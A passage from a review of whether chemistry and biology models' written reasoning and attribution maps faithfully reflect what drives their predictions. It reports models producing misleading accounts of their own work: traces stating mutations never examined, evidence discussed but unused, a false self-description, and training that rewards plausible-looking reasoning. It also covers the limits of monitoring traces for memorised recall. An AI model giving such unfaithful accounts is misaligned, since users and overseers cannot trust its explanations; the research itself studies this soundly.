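Replacing the trace with one about a different molecule turned about 30% of Chem-R's correct answers wrong, far more than altering the group names did. The answers must therefore depend on something in the trace besides those names.

Li and colleagues suspected the pieces of SMILES that Chem-R writes before its answer. Suppose a caption describes aspirin, whose SMILES is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. A model might first write c1ccccc1C(=O)O, a benzene ring with a carboxylic acid, and later extend it into the full structure. This fragment records how far the model has got, like a carried digit in long addition, but a reader can't learn from it why the answer is aspirin.

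To test this, the researchers took correct answers whose traces contained such a draft and replaced the draft with a valid SMILES string for the wrong structure, leaving the prose unchanged. This made twice as many answers wrong as altering the group names in the same traces. It also made more answers wrong than blanking out the draft, which suggests that the false structure led the model towards a wrong answer, beyond the effect of losing the draft. The effect was not limited to traces where the draft was already the finished answer. In 77% of the traces the draft was only part of the molecule, and replacing it there made 11.5% of answers wrong.

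They conclude that a chemical chain of thought is "a hallucination-prone molecular scratchpad". Most of the reasons it gives in words have little influence on the answer, so it is not a faithful explanation. The model does use some of what it wrote, though, which makes the chain of thought more than a justification added afterwards.

The evidence that the prose has little effect is stronger than the evidence that the working notes matter. Nearly nine in ten answers survived a wrong draft. A SMILES fragment also contains more information than the name of a single group, and it is in the same notation as the answer, so the model may copy from it. About 70% of answers survived a swap of the whole trace, and the damage to the rest is also ambiguous. The swap removes the right notes and supplies wrong ones, so the damage shows that the new trace misled the model, but not how much the old one had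 helped.

Li and colleagues included ChemDFM-R as a contrast because it drafts SMILES in only 8% of its correct traces. Yet when they corrupted those few drafts, 7.3% of the answers became wrong, not far below Chem-R's figure. For most of ChemDFM-R's traces, and for ether0, the evidence is indirect. The researchers estimated how much a small change to each token's internal representation would affect the probability of the answer. Compared with the average token, SMILES fragments had 2.5 times the influence in Chem-R, 1.6 times in ether0 and 1.2 times in ChemDFM-R. ChemDFM-R's answers seemed to depend more on words for molecular scaffolds, positions and names. The researchers treat these scores only as signs of which tokens might matter, and make the causal claim only for drafts in Chem-R and a retrained version of it. If the pattern holds, a test that examines only SMILES would miss much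 of what ChemDFM-R uses.

### Reasoning that improves accuracy or impresses experts

Some developers of chemistry models report that written reasoning makes their models more accurate, or that experts find it sound. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) introduced ether0, a model they trained by reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples with the reasoning removed. The model that reasoned did better on most tasks. Its advantage was largest when proposing a molecule with a given formula or given groups and smaller when predicting reactions. Reasoning showed no clear benefit when editing a molecule to change its solubility or completing a partial SMILES string.

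This is good evidence that writing something first can help. But as *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out, better accuracy could come from the visible text, the extra computation or the internal states that the text helps to organise. The comparison with ether0 didn't alter the reasoning or replace it with filler of the same length, so the model could have gained from having room to draft structures even if its stated reasons had no effect.

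One of ether0's traces suggests how this could happen. The model had to work out the structure of azaleatin, a natural compound whose name it apparently hadn't learned. It called the molecule "Quercetin-C", meaning quercetin with an extra methyl group, and reached the right structure. No chemist would recognise that name, but it may have worked as a label for a structure the model was tracking. Testing this would require altering the label or what the trace attached to it.

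Narayanan and colleagues also paid five experts, four with doctorates and one doctoral student, to rate 15 traces each. One criterion, "Faithful", was whether the model had reached its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps. The experts found the reasoning generally coherent. But they could judge only from the text, so their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Training had also selected for traces that looked good. As reinforcement learning improved ether0's answers, its reasoning began to include made-up chemicals, garbled formatting and foreign scripts. Before the next stage of training, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to remove the bad traces. They told it to judge typos, formatting and relevance, but not to judge the accuracy of scientific claims or compare the SMILES in the reasoning with the SMILES in the answer. The filter was therefore not designed to catch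 a fluent trace about a chemical group that the molecule didn't have. People preferred the resulting traces, and accuracy rose by a few percentage points.

The evidence that MPPReasoner uses the reasoning it writes is weaker. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Large Language Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained this model to predict properties such as whether a compound enters the brain. They measured how often a model ranks a molecule that has the property above one that lacks it; guessing would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.60 for the original model to 0.82 on four datasets used in training, and from 0.68 to 0.80 on four others. They did not train a version that answered without reasoning, so the gain might come from the training rather than the written reasoning.

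The prompt also gives MPPReasoner the five most similar molecules in the training set, with their known labels. If four of the five are toxic, the model could predict toxicity from those labels and then write a paragraph about the molecule's functional groups. Training rewards the model for discussing these examples, but no experiment changed the labels or the written reasoning to test which the model relied on.

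GPT-4o graded MPPReasoner's reasoning at 7.73 out of 10 for logic, accuracy and conciseness, ahead of 6.72 for the next-best model. To validate these grades, Zhuang and colleagues compared them with experts' grades on 60 traces and found close agreement, with a correlation of 0.82. All 60 came from other models, though, and MPPReasoner's training had rewarded particular features of its text. One reward was for describing the molecule's structure:

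reward = structural features both present and mentioned ÷ all structural features present

One reward gives full marks to a trace that names all four features of a molecule, even if it also names three that the molecule doesn't have. Another reward checked that the reasoning's conclusion agreed with the final answer, but a justification written for an answer already chosen would also pass that check.

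### Tests of larger models

Li and colleagues tested small models, and larger ones might reason differently. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparable study of leading commercial models. It tested eight models on 5,620 problems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have since replaced these. The eight models had to fill in a template designed by chemists, giving a short rationale and a result for each step, such as a count of rings or the site of a reaction, and software checked the results.

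On one task, the models had to decide whether two SMILES strings described the same molecule. They were right 86.9% of the time on average, but only about 30% of their reasoning traces passed every check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate, with 96.7% of its answers correct and 45% of its traces passing. GPT-5.2 was right 90.7% of the time, with 23% of its traces passing. When asked to delete part of a molecule, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no gap, with 98.7% of its answers correct and 98% of its traces passing. GPT-5.2 still showed a large gap on that task, with 85.3% of its answers correct and 24% of its traces passing.

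These pass rates are strict because one wrong entry fails the whole trace. Some checks compare a model's steps with reference steps that other language models wrote after seeing the correct answer, so a valid alternative route could fail. For matching SMILES strings, however, the checks that use no reference gave almost the same pass rate, so the reference steps don't explain that result. Larger models therefore also write false steps beside correct answers. Their rates can't be compared directly with Chem-R's, because a required template may prompt claims that a model would not have made in its own reasoning.

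Guo and colleagues checked whether the steps were correct but did not alter them to see whether the answers changed. In one experiment that came close, they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 correct intermediate results in the prompt, without giving away the answer, and its accuracy at matching SMILES strings rose from 86.3% to 100%. The model can evidently use such results when they are in the question, which fits the strong effect of the question on Chem-R. The experiment does not show whether the model relies as much on results it has written itself. Researchers could test this by inserting a wrong result into its half-finished trace and letting it continue, since DeepSeek-V3.2's weights are public.

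## Do protein, genome and cell models explain what they read in the data?

The chemistry models discussed so far took in only text, so a reader could see all of their input. Biological reasoning models also take in a protein, a stretch of DNA or a cell's gene activity, which a second neural network converts into numbers. Most receive written notes about the same protein, gene or cell as well. If the notes reveal the answer, a model can write a detailed account of a sequence that had almost no effect on its conclusion.

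In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) found this problem in two of the six models they tested, BioReason and BioReason-Pro. The other four depended on their biological data, but one of them still gave a poor explanation. When asked which genes supported its answer, it mostly listed genes that nearly every cell uses.

### How a sequence enters a language model

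The converting network, or encoder, has learned patterns from large collections of natural sequences. It outputs a list of numbers for each position. A smaller network reshapes those lists to match the ones the language model uses for words, and they go into the prompt beside the written question. The model computes

(answer, trace) = f(q, z, t)

where q is the question, z is the encoder's representation of the sequence or cell, and t is the accompanying text. A person looking at the prompt can check t but not z.

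BioReason predicts which disease a mutation contributes to. Its z contains the normal and mutated versions of a stretch of DNA, encoded by Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its t gives the chromosome, the name of the mutated gene, and the genes that work with it in the cell. In one question the gene is FUS and the answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which a geneticist could probably guess from the gene's name. Fang and colleagues answered 93.2% of the test questions correctly just by looking up each gene's most common disease in the training questions.

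BioReason-Pro predicts a protein's function as a set of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary with entries such as "DNA binding". It encodes the protein with ESM3, a protein language model. Its prompt names the organism and the protein's entries in InterPro, a database of protein families. The prompt also includes a first guess at the Gene Ontology terms by another model, GO-GPT, so BioReason-Pro starts with a draft of the answer.

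### Scrambling the biological data

A perturbation test changes one input and keeps the others fixed. Fang and colleagues shuffled the order of the DNA bases and gave BioReason the new encoding with the same text. Shuffling keeps the length and composition of the DNA but destroys the mutation. The model answered 84.7% of 1,449 questions correctly with both the real and the shuffled DNA. Its accuracy fell far more when the gene's name was removed from the text.

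The DNA did have some influence. Shuffling it changed 101 answers, but accuracy barely changed because 35 went from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right. BioReason-Pro was more sensitive. Its predicted terms changed for 46.8% of 14,102 human proteins, usually only slightly, improving for 11.2% and getting worse for 10.8%. A complete account of one of these answers might therefore have to mention the sequence, even though its effect was more like noise than evidence.

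The table compares the six models, but their scores are not comparable between rows. BioReason-Pro's score is an F score, F = 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of predicted terms that are correct and r is the share of correct terms that the model predicted. More informative terms count for more.

| Model and biological input | Score with real data | Score with scrambled data | Input that the answer followed in conflicts |
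|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason, DNA | 84.7% | 84.7% | Gene and pathway text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro, protein sequence | 0.855 | 0.856 | GO-GPT's guesses, 99.7% |
| ChatNT, DNA | 98.8% | 50.2% | No text to conflict with the DNA |
| Prot2Text-V2, protein sequence | – | 0.177 lower | Protein sequence, 97.0% |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale, list of active genes | 44.6% | 35.1% | List of active genes, 93.7% |
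| CellWhisperer, gene activity | 0.98 | 0.53 | Gene activity, 96.1% |

ChatNT answers questions such as whether a stretch of DNA contains a splice donor, one of the sites where a cell cuts the RNA copy of a gene. Half the correct answers are yes, so shuffling reduced the model to guessing. Prot2Text-V2 describes a protein's function. The table gives the loss in similarity to the reference description when the model isn't given the protein's name or species. CellWhisperer's score measures how well a cell's own data support its correct label, compared with data from other types of cell. Its figures in the table are for one collection of immune cells. In lung cells, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.25.

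Cell2Sentence-Scale is given a cell as a list of up to 1,000 gene names, ordered from most to least active, and names the cell's type. Changing the order lowered its accuracy. In a more informative test, Fang and colleagues deleted the genes that are unusually active in the cell's true type, and accuracy fell from 44.6% to 12.7%. When they deleted the same number of other genes with similar activity, accuracy stayed at 44.6%. This shows that the model uses the genes a biologist would want it to use.

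A model might do badly on a shuffled protein because the input is nonsense, even if it made no sensible use of the real one. A shuffled protein resembles nothing in nature, and nobody can say what the right answer for it would be. Fang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every input was real.

### Mixing two proteins in one prompt

In an evidence conflict, the sequence comes from one protein, genome or cell and the text from another. The model computes f(q, z_A, t_B), and its answer shows whether it followed the sequence (A) or the text (B). Fang and colleagues mostly used cases that the model had answered correctly when all the inputs agreed, so the result is unlikely to come from a failure to interpret either input.

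When BioReason was given the DNA of one case and the text of another, it named the disease that matched the text 97.9% of the time. The test of BioReason-Pro used pairs of proteins from the same family that differed in one property, such as whether they bind DNA. When GO-GPT's guess conflicted with other inputs, BioReason-Pro followed the guess 99.7% of the time, even when the sequence and the InterPro entries both contradicted it. By contrast, when Prot2Text-V2 was given a protein's sequence with another protein's name, its description matched the sequence 97% of the time.

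GO-GPT bases its predictions on the protein's sequence, so BioReason-Pro's answers depend on the sequence indirectly. But the prompt contains only those predictions, not the sequence features that led to them, so BioReason-Pro cannot report those features. It may also add little to the predictions it receives. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) gave it predictions from a newer version of GO-GPT. Those predictions scored 0.662 by themselves, and BioReason-Pro's answers scored 0.655.

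The difference between the models may come from their training. BioReason and BioReason-Pro always had text that predicted the answer, so they had little need to learn to use the encoder's numbers. ChatNT, CellWhisperer and Cell2Sentence-Scale trained without such text. Prot2Text-V2 trained with the protein's name and species each replaced by "unknown" 80% of the time. Fang and colleagues offer this only as an observation, because the six models also differ in design, size and task. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the text and one without.

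### Was there anything useful to ignore?

Ignoring an input is a flaw only if the input contains something useful, so Fang and colleagues tested whether the encoders' output was informative. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer directly from z. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the language model uses it or could easily learn to.

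The result for BioReason is weak. The researchers selected 165 questions in which the same text appeared with different DNA and the correct disease varied. Always choosing the most common disease for each text gave 70.8% accuracy, and the probe reached 73.6%. The difference, about five questions, came from questions about a single gene, PRNP. The DNA representation may contain little information that isn't in the text.

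The evidence for proteins is better. The researchers measured how often a protein with a given property ranked above a relative without it, where guessing would score 0.5. For DNA binding, a probe trained on the numbers that BioReason-Pro receives scored 0.898, compared with 0.736 for BioReason-Pro itself. The probe was slightly better at identifying which proteins go to particular compartments of the cell (0.921 against 0.890) and slightly worse on enzyme activity (0.713 against 0.729). A probe trained for one property has an easier task than a model that must list everything a protein does, but the gap for DNA binding is large enough to suggest that BioReason-Pro didn't use some of the useful information it received.

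More accurate models did not necessarily make better use of the sequence. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.7%, but the real DNA helped the model no more than before. Fang and colleagues found no consistent link between accuracy and use of the DNA across 42 versions of the model. Even training it to name the changed bases had little effect on how it predicted disease. The results for Cell2Sentence-Scale were more reassuring, because its larger version was both more accurate and more dependent on the characteristic genes.

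### Explanations of unused evidence

BioReason's traces begin by stating which DNA base replaced which, the mutation's position in the genome, the chromosome and the gene. The later steps lead from the gene to a disease. Fang and colleagues compared the opening step with the real mutation in 145 questions that they had kept out of training. The version trained with reinforcement learning wrote that a T had become a C in all 145, including 34 where the mutation was not a single-base change. It wrote the same thing when they shuffled the DNA. This was correct for only the 7.2% of single-base changes that were T to C. The trace also includes a position in the genome, which the prompt doesn't supply.

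The steps from gene to disease may be more faithful, since accuracy falls most when the gene's name is missing. The explanation's opening misleadingly suggests that the model examined the mutation and reasoned from it. That step would matter most to a clinician deciding whether a particular variant is harmful.

BioReason-Pro had a different problem, in that its traces sometimes described a property that its final answers left out. Fang and colleagues gave the model the sequence of protein A and GO-GPT's predictions for it, but the InterPro entries of protein B. In 53 such prompts, B's entries implied a property that A was not known to have. All 53 traces quoted those entries, and 23 also described the property in new words, but none of the final answers included it. For example, one trace named a module that recognises DNA, but the list of functions that followed had no DNA-binding term.

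Setting B's entries aside may have been sensible, because the other two inputs supported A, but an explanation of the answer would still have to say why they were set aside. The researchers searched the traces for mentions of the property, which can't show whether any trace gave a reason. The test does show that a long discussion of a piece of evidence in these traces doesn't indicate that the evidence affected the answer.

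Cell2Sentence-Scale normally gives only a label, so Fang and colleagues asked it to add the genes that supported its choice. It named about 65 per cell, and at least 93.9% of them were in the cell's gene list. But between 63% and 85% of the named genes, depending on the collection of cells, were for parts of the ribosome, the machinery all cells use to make proteins. Only 10.6% were characteristic of the cell's true type, fewer than the 16.2% expected from random picks from the same list.

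The first five genes were more relevant, at 21.6%. When the model mistook a cell for another type in the collection, its first five genes tended to be characteristic of the wrong type, so the start of the explanation supported whichever label the model had given. Better instructions barely helped. When asked for at most ten distinctive genes and no ribosomal ones, the model listed 62 on average, and 70% were ribosomal. Asking for an explanation also lowered accuracy from 45% to 41%.

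Cell2Sentence-Scale is the clearest case of a model that uses the right inputs but doesn't explain itself properly. The deletion test shows that it relies on characteristic genes to name a cell, but its explanations list those genes among others without singling them out.

### RumiFold's internal record of a protein

RumiFold has no annotations to rely on. Lu and colleagues built it by adding trainable components to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, and training it to predict a protein's structure from an encoding of its sequence. They also trained it on questions about its own predicted structures. It predicts structures about as accurately as some small models dedicated to that task. On a test of protein function it scored 0.683, against 0.666 for GO-GPT and 0.655 for BioReason-Pro.

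RumiFold processes the protein twice before it receives a question. On the second pass, each of its 36 layers stores two lists of numbers for every residue, called a key and a value. The key determines which parts of the model draw on that residue, and the value is what they take from it. Lu and colleagues call all these lists together the protein's memory. This memory is RumiFold's only source of information about the protein when it answers a question, so the researchers could edit it and see whether the answer changed.

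The researchers began with 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold had correctly identified as catalytic. In each, they replaced the residues that carry out the reaction, and two neighbours on either side, with alanine, a small amino acid that can't do the same chemistry. When RumiFold folded the altered proteins from scratch, it no longer classified 32% of them as catalytic. Altering the same number of other residues changed only 3% of classifications.

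Next they kept the altered sequence but restored the original memory at only the catalytic residues. The results below are for enzymes of 80 to 500 residues, for which they ran every version of the experiment.

| What the researchers restored | Lost answers that returned |
|---|---|
| Memory at the catalytic residues | 90% |
| Only the values at those residues | 64% |
| Only the keys at those residues | 26% |
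| Memory at the same number of other residues | 3% |

In this experiment, restoring a few entries was enough to bring back the answer, which shows that the model uses the information in them, whereas a linear probe can show only that the information is present. Wendler (2026) similarly swapped internal values between proteins to study ESMFold, a structure predictor that writes no explanations.

The 90% result has limits. RumiFold's answer stayed the same for about two thirds of the enzymes when they lost their catalytic residues, perhaps because an altered enzyme still looks like a member of its family. RumiFold also poorly distinguishes harmful single mutations from harmless ones. Its answer changed for 12% of mutations known to harm an enzyme and 7% of those known to be harmless. RumiFold gave the expected yes or no at every step and in every control for only 48 of the 264 enzymes in a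 sample.

Lu and colleagues also examined one human protein, TMEM68, in detail. Scientists discovered in 2023 that it makes fats called triacylglycerols and stops working without the histidine His130. RumiFold's training included no functional site for this protein. When the model named the protein's function, His130 received 11% of the model's attention (the weight the answer places on each residue), more than any of the other 323 residues. Erasing His130 from the memory lowered the model's probability of calling the protein catalytic from 0.85 to 0.65.

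The researchers chose this example, and they say they "do not claim that the model's attention finds active sites in general". Across 369 enzymes, erasing the known active site affected the answer much less than erasing the residues with the most attention. Attention picked out known sites only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each residue lies inside the protein. A biologist who treated the most-attended residue as the active site would often be wrong, even when that residue mattered to the model.

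### The residues RumiFold cites in writing

RumiFold can also write that a protein "binds zinc at Cys 14". If the model based this claim on its record of residue 14, erasing that record should usually remove the claim. Lu and colleagues report in their appendices that the model still made the claim 93% of the time after the record was erased.

The claim may still be right, and it may come from the protein. The folding passes mix information between residues, so the records of other residues could contain the fact that Cys 14 binds zinc. But the model made little use of residue 14's own record, which a reader would assume it had relied on.

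During training, RumiFold learned to name a protein's functional residues first, then explain what they imply, and then state the function. Lu and colleagues checked such answers from an earlier version of the model for 113 proteins. The residues and the function were both right for 57 proteins, both wrong for 18, and only one was right for the other 38. In one answer, the model correctly identified an aspartate as the active site, then called the protein a serine protease, a class of enzyme whose key residue is a serine.

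These counts measure how often the stated evidence and the conclusion agree with the facts, but not whether the evidence led to the conclusion. To test this, the researchers put RumiFold's own residue predictions in its prompt before asking for the function. Its score fell from 0.682 to 0.624. The score was 0.623 when they moved the residues to random positions, and 0.625 when they used the predictions for a different protein.

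Writing out the evidence therefore made RumiFold's function predictions worse, and the content of that evidence made no difference. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Chem-R, where changing the names of chemical groups in the trace rarely changed the molecule. The pattern is more striking in RumiFold because experiments on its memory show that it has an internal record of the protein and uses it. The written evidence is largely separate from that record. Lu and colleagues describe the format as a way to see what the model associates with a protein, "not as evidence of how it computes".

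RumiFold's statements about itself are no more dependable. When asked "What were you trained on?" with insulin loaded, a version of the model answered, "I was trained as a nurse." The researchers treat such replies as anecdotes, but this one is easy to check.

### Do frontier models reason about folding or remember it?

General-purpose models have recently begun working on proteins without an attached encoder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins using reasoning and code, and laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs bind their targets. Such a model can describe a fold much as a biochemist would, noting that a stretch of alternating water-loving and water-avoiding residues probably forms a strand.

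The narration could accurately describe how the model got its answer. The model might instead have recalled the structure of that protein or a close relative. Or it might have applied statistical patterns learned from millions of sequences, as a protein language model does, without putting them into words. In either case, the narration would be unfaithful even if its biochemistry were correct.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much these models depend on databases of known sequences and structures. Twelve coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had to predict protein structures from CASP16, a recent round of the field's main blind competition, without using any other neural network. Their scores are averages of GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2,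 scored 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them.

With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3, the specialised structure predictor, on proteins that had a similar solved structure to copy from. Where a search found no such structure, they scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3. Much of their success evidently depends on finding a similar structure and adapting it. Human modellers used this respectable method for decades, and an agent that reports which structure it started from gives a useful, checkable explanation. The agents were much worse at judging their own results. Standard physics-based scores barely beat chance at picking the better of an agent's two attempts, so an agent that cites one of these scores to justify its choice offers weak evidence.

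The 24.1 that remains without databases is harder to interpret, because removing the databases does not remove what a model learned in training. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, shows that this can be a great deal. Tu gave 22 language models the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the same residues in a shuffled order. The difference in accuracy measures what a model knows about real sequences:

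sequence knowledge = accuracy on real proteins − accuracy on shuffled proteins

Tu used 668 microbial proteins from 167 families with no known function, no solved structure and at most three papers each. Famous proteins would have been unsuitable because their sequences appear in many papers. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real sequences and 9% on the shuffled ones, a difference of 45 points. The difference was 32.5 points for the best open protein language model in the comparison, 27.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and close to 1 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

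Tu concludes that recent Claude models trained on large numbers of protein sequences. Like protein language models, they did better on families with more members. They could also predict 56 proteins that had no close earlier relative and first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. They can't have memorised those sequences, and written reasoning seems unlikely to explain the result, since Tu kept the models' thinking at its lowest setting. The models have apparently learned general patterns in how proteins vary.

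This test covered sequences rather than folding, but the model that knew the most about sequences, Fable 5.2, was also the best at folding in Zheng's comparison. This may be a coincidence, since Fable 5.2 is a strong model in general. Still, unstated sequence patterns could plausibly be part of what its folding explanations leave out. The near-zero scores for GPT and Gemini suggest that their folding explanations leave out something else.

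In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang asked whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, and monitored its reasoning for memorised material. This monitoring can detect recall when a model names the protein or quotes a known structure, but it can't rule out recall when the model does neither, because the hint tests show that traces often omit what decided the answer. An experimenter could learn more by editing the trace, for example by changing "helix" to "strand" after the model writes that residues 10 to 18 form a helix. If the model relies on what it wrote, its coordinates for those residues should change too.

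## Do highlighted atoms and residues show what a prediction model relies on?

Most prediction models in chemistry and biology output a solubility, a toxicity score or a structure, not text. A separate attribution method then scores atoms or residues by how much they supposedly mattered to the prediction. When researchers know which atoms a model relies on, the better methods usually rank those atoms near the top. But many of these methods also highlight atoms in molecules where none should stand out. For real properties such as toxicity, nobody knows in advance which atoms a model uses, so it is hard to check whether a convincing picture is right.

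### Scoring the parts of a small molecule

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a molecule contains at least one halogen, such as bromine or chlorine, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for 1-bromo-2-chloroethane (BrCCCl in SMILES), which has a bromine on one carbon and a chlorine on the other. A good attribution should highlight the bromine and the chlorine.

The simplest method is masking. Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction*, hide one group u of a molecule G at a time and record how much the output f changes:

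a(u) = f(G) − f(G without u)

If we mask the bromine, the chlorine is still there, so the output stays at 1 and the bromine scores 0. The chlorine scores 0 for the same reason, even though the output depends only on these two atoms.

Gradient times input is cheaper, because one backward pass through a network scores every part at once:

wᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a number describing part i, and the derivative measures how quickly the output changes when that number changes slightly. Let b and c equal 1 when the bromine and chlorine are present. The model could compute its rule as 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c). The derivative with respect to b is 1 − c, which is 0 when the chlorine is present, so the bromine scores 0 again.

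Shapley values, the basis of a popular family of methods called SHAP, come from game theory, where they divide winnings among players. Each part's score is the change it makes when added to the molecule, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. For the two halogens,

φ(Br) = ½[f(Br) − f(neither)] + ½[f(both) − f(Cl)] = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

The chlorine also gets ½. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, which here is the output with both halogens hidden. With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so for most molecules programs estimate the scores from a sample of them.

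Shapley values have a weakness too, which appears if we compare this model with one that outputs 1 only when both halogens are present.

| Model's rule | Masking (Br, Cl) | Gradient times input (Br, Cl) | Shapley (Br, Cl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either halogen is enough | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both halogens are necessary | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

The Shapley scores are identical, so a chemist can't tell from them whether replacing one halogen would change the prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) prove in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that SHAP has perfect "consistency", meaning that a model always gives the same prediction to two inputs with the same explanation. This is because the scores add up to the output. We can therefore recover the prediction from the scores, but not the rule the model used to produce it.

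Some researchers use attention maps instead, treating an atom or residue as important if the model gives it a large attention weight. In *Explainable Molecular Property Prediction*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which attention weights disagreed with other measures of importance. Their method multiplies attention by a gradient score, because gradients alone can miss interactions between chemical groups.

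Many molecular property predictors are graph neural networks, which give each atom a list of numbers and repeatedly update it using the lists of neighbouring atoms. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) describes several attribution methods designed for these networks. GNNExplainer learns a mask that hides as much of the molecule as possible while preserving the prediction. SubgraphX searches for a fragment with a high Shapley value. DnX trains a simpler network to imitate the original and explains the simpler one, so its explanation can be wrong about the original where the two networks differ.

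### Molecules that would change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation gives a similar molecule for which the model makes a different prediction. If d measures how different two molecules are, the counterfactual x′ for a molecule x is

x′ = the molecule with the smallest d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Replacing the halogens one at a time and then together can show which of the two halogen rules the model uses. If the rule requires both halogens, replacing one changes the prediction, but if either is enough, the prediction changes only when both are replaced.

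*Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* (Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, 2022) introduced the method behind the software package exmol. The method writes the molecule in SELFIES, a text notation in which every string represents a valid molecule. It then deletes, inserts or replaces symbols in the string, making up to two changes at a time, until it has about 3,000 variants. It runs the model on all of them and groups similar variants. Among the variants whose prediction changed, it returns the one closest to the original molecule from each of several groups. For a numerical property, the user sets how large the change must be, and Wellawatte and colleagues required a tenfold change in solubility.

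In one example, a model predicted that a molecule containing a carboxylic acid would not enter the brain. Two of the counterfactuals removed the acid, and a third replaced it with an alcohol and added to the carbon chains. The researchers summarised the explanation as "It would cross the blood–brain barrier if the carboxylic acid were removed".

This is true of the model's predictions, because the program ran the model on the altered molecules. It is less informative about how the model works. The model's inputs were calculated descriptors of each molecule, such as its weight, rather than a list of its chemical groups. Removing an acid group changes many descriptors at once, and the counterfactual doesn't identify which ones changed the prediction. The search may also miss other small edits that would have the same effect. Whether the altered molecule would enter a real brain depends on whether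 the model is right.

### Planting a rule and looking for it

Researchers can test an attribution method by labeling molecules with a rule they choose, training a model on the labels, and checking whether the method highlights the atoms in the rule. McCloskey and colleagues (2019) did this with invented rules for which molecules bind to a protein. They found that networks could make no errors on new test molecules and still have learned false patterns. An attribution that missed the atoms in the rule may therefore have accurately shown what the network had learned. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2020) later used computable rules of this kind to compare attribution methods for graph networks.

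The older molecular test sets have a single task each, such as detecting a benzene ring. B-XAIC has seven tasks and 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens, respectively. Three others are to detect an indole (a pair of fused rings common in nature), more than four rings, and a ring of more than six atoms. The last task is to detect any of 480 patterns that chemists associate with false positives in drug screening.

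To check whether their best network had learned the rules, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the decisive atoms with carbon. A network that relied on those atoms should miss the pattern after the change. The network's F score (the kind of measure also used for BioReason-Pro) fell from 99.8% to zero for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles. For the drug-screening patterns it fell only from 94% to 40%, so the network may have used other clues on that task. On most of the other tasks, the researchers had good reason to expect a faithful attribution to highlight the planted atoms.

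They then scored each method in two ways. On molecules that contain the pattern, they measured how often a relevant atom outranked an irrelevant one, where guessing would score 0.5. On molecules without it, they measured how often the method gave no atom an unusually high or low score. For example, if a model correctly predicts that a molecule has no boron, there is no particular atom to highlight. The table gives averages over the seven tasks for a selection of the methods.

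| Attribution method | Relevant atoms ranked above others | No atom singled out when the pattern is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (modified gradients) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution (modified gradients) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
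| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| FastDnX (a faster version of DnX) | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The methods that were best at finding a pattern usually also highlighted atoms when the pattern was absent. Integrated gradients did this in about six of every ten molecules without the pattern. A chemist would see a few highlighted atoms and reasonably assume that they explained the result. PGMExplainer and SubgraphX rarely highlighted atoms when the pattern was absent, but they were worse at finding real patterns. All the methods did best on single atoms and worst on rings.

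The errors came mostly from the attribution methods. When Proszewska and colleagues counted only molecules that the network had classified correctly, almost every score stayed within 0.06 of its original value. Some methods highlighted atoms next to the right ones, perhaps because a graph network spreads information between neighbours. A single method could also give conflicting results for atoms and bonds. On molecules without the pattern, deconvolution usually highlighted no atoms but often highlighted bonds.

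However, the scores for absent patterns may somewhat understate how faithful the explanations are. They rest on the assumption that a network which finds no boron has treated every atom alike, but the network might be more sensitive to some atoms than others. An explanation that highlights some atoms more than others would then be faithful to the network even though it doesn't match the rule. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that the network uses only the planted atoms.

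The same problem arises when attributions for a poorly trained network look wrong. On the ring-counting task, networks that made better predictions also had much better attributions, with a correlation of 0.93. Some of the poor attributions may accurately describe networks that never learned to count rings.

### Fidelity scores and textbook chemistry

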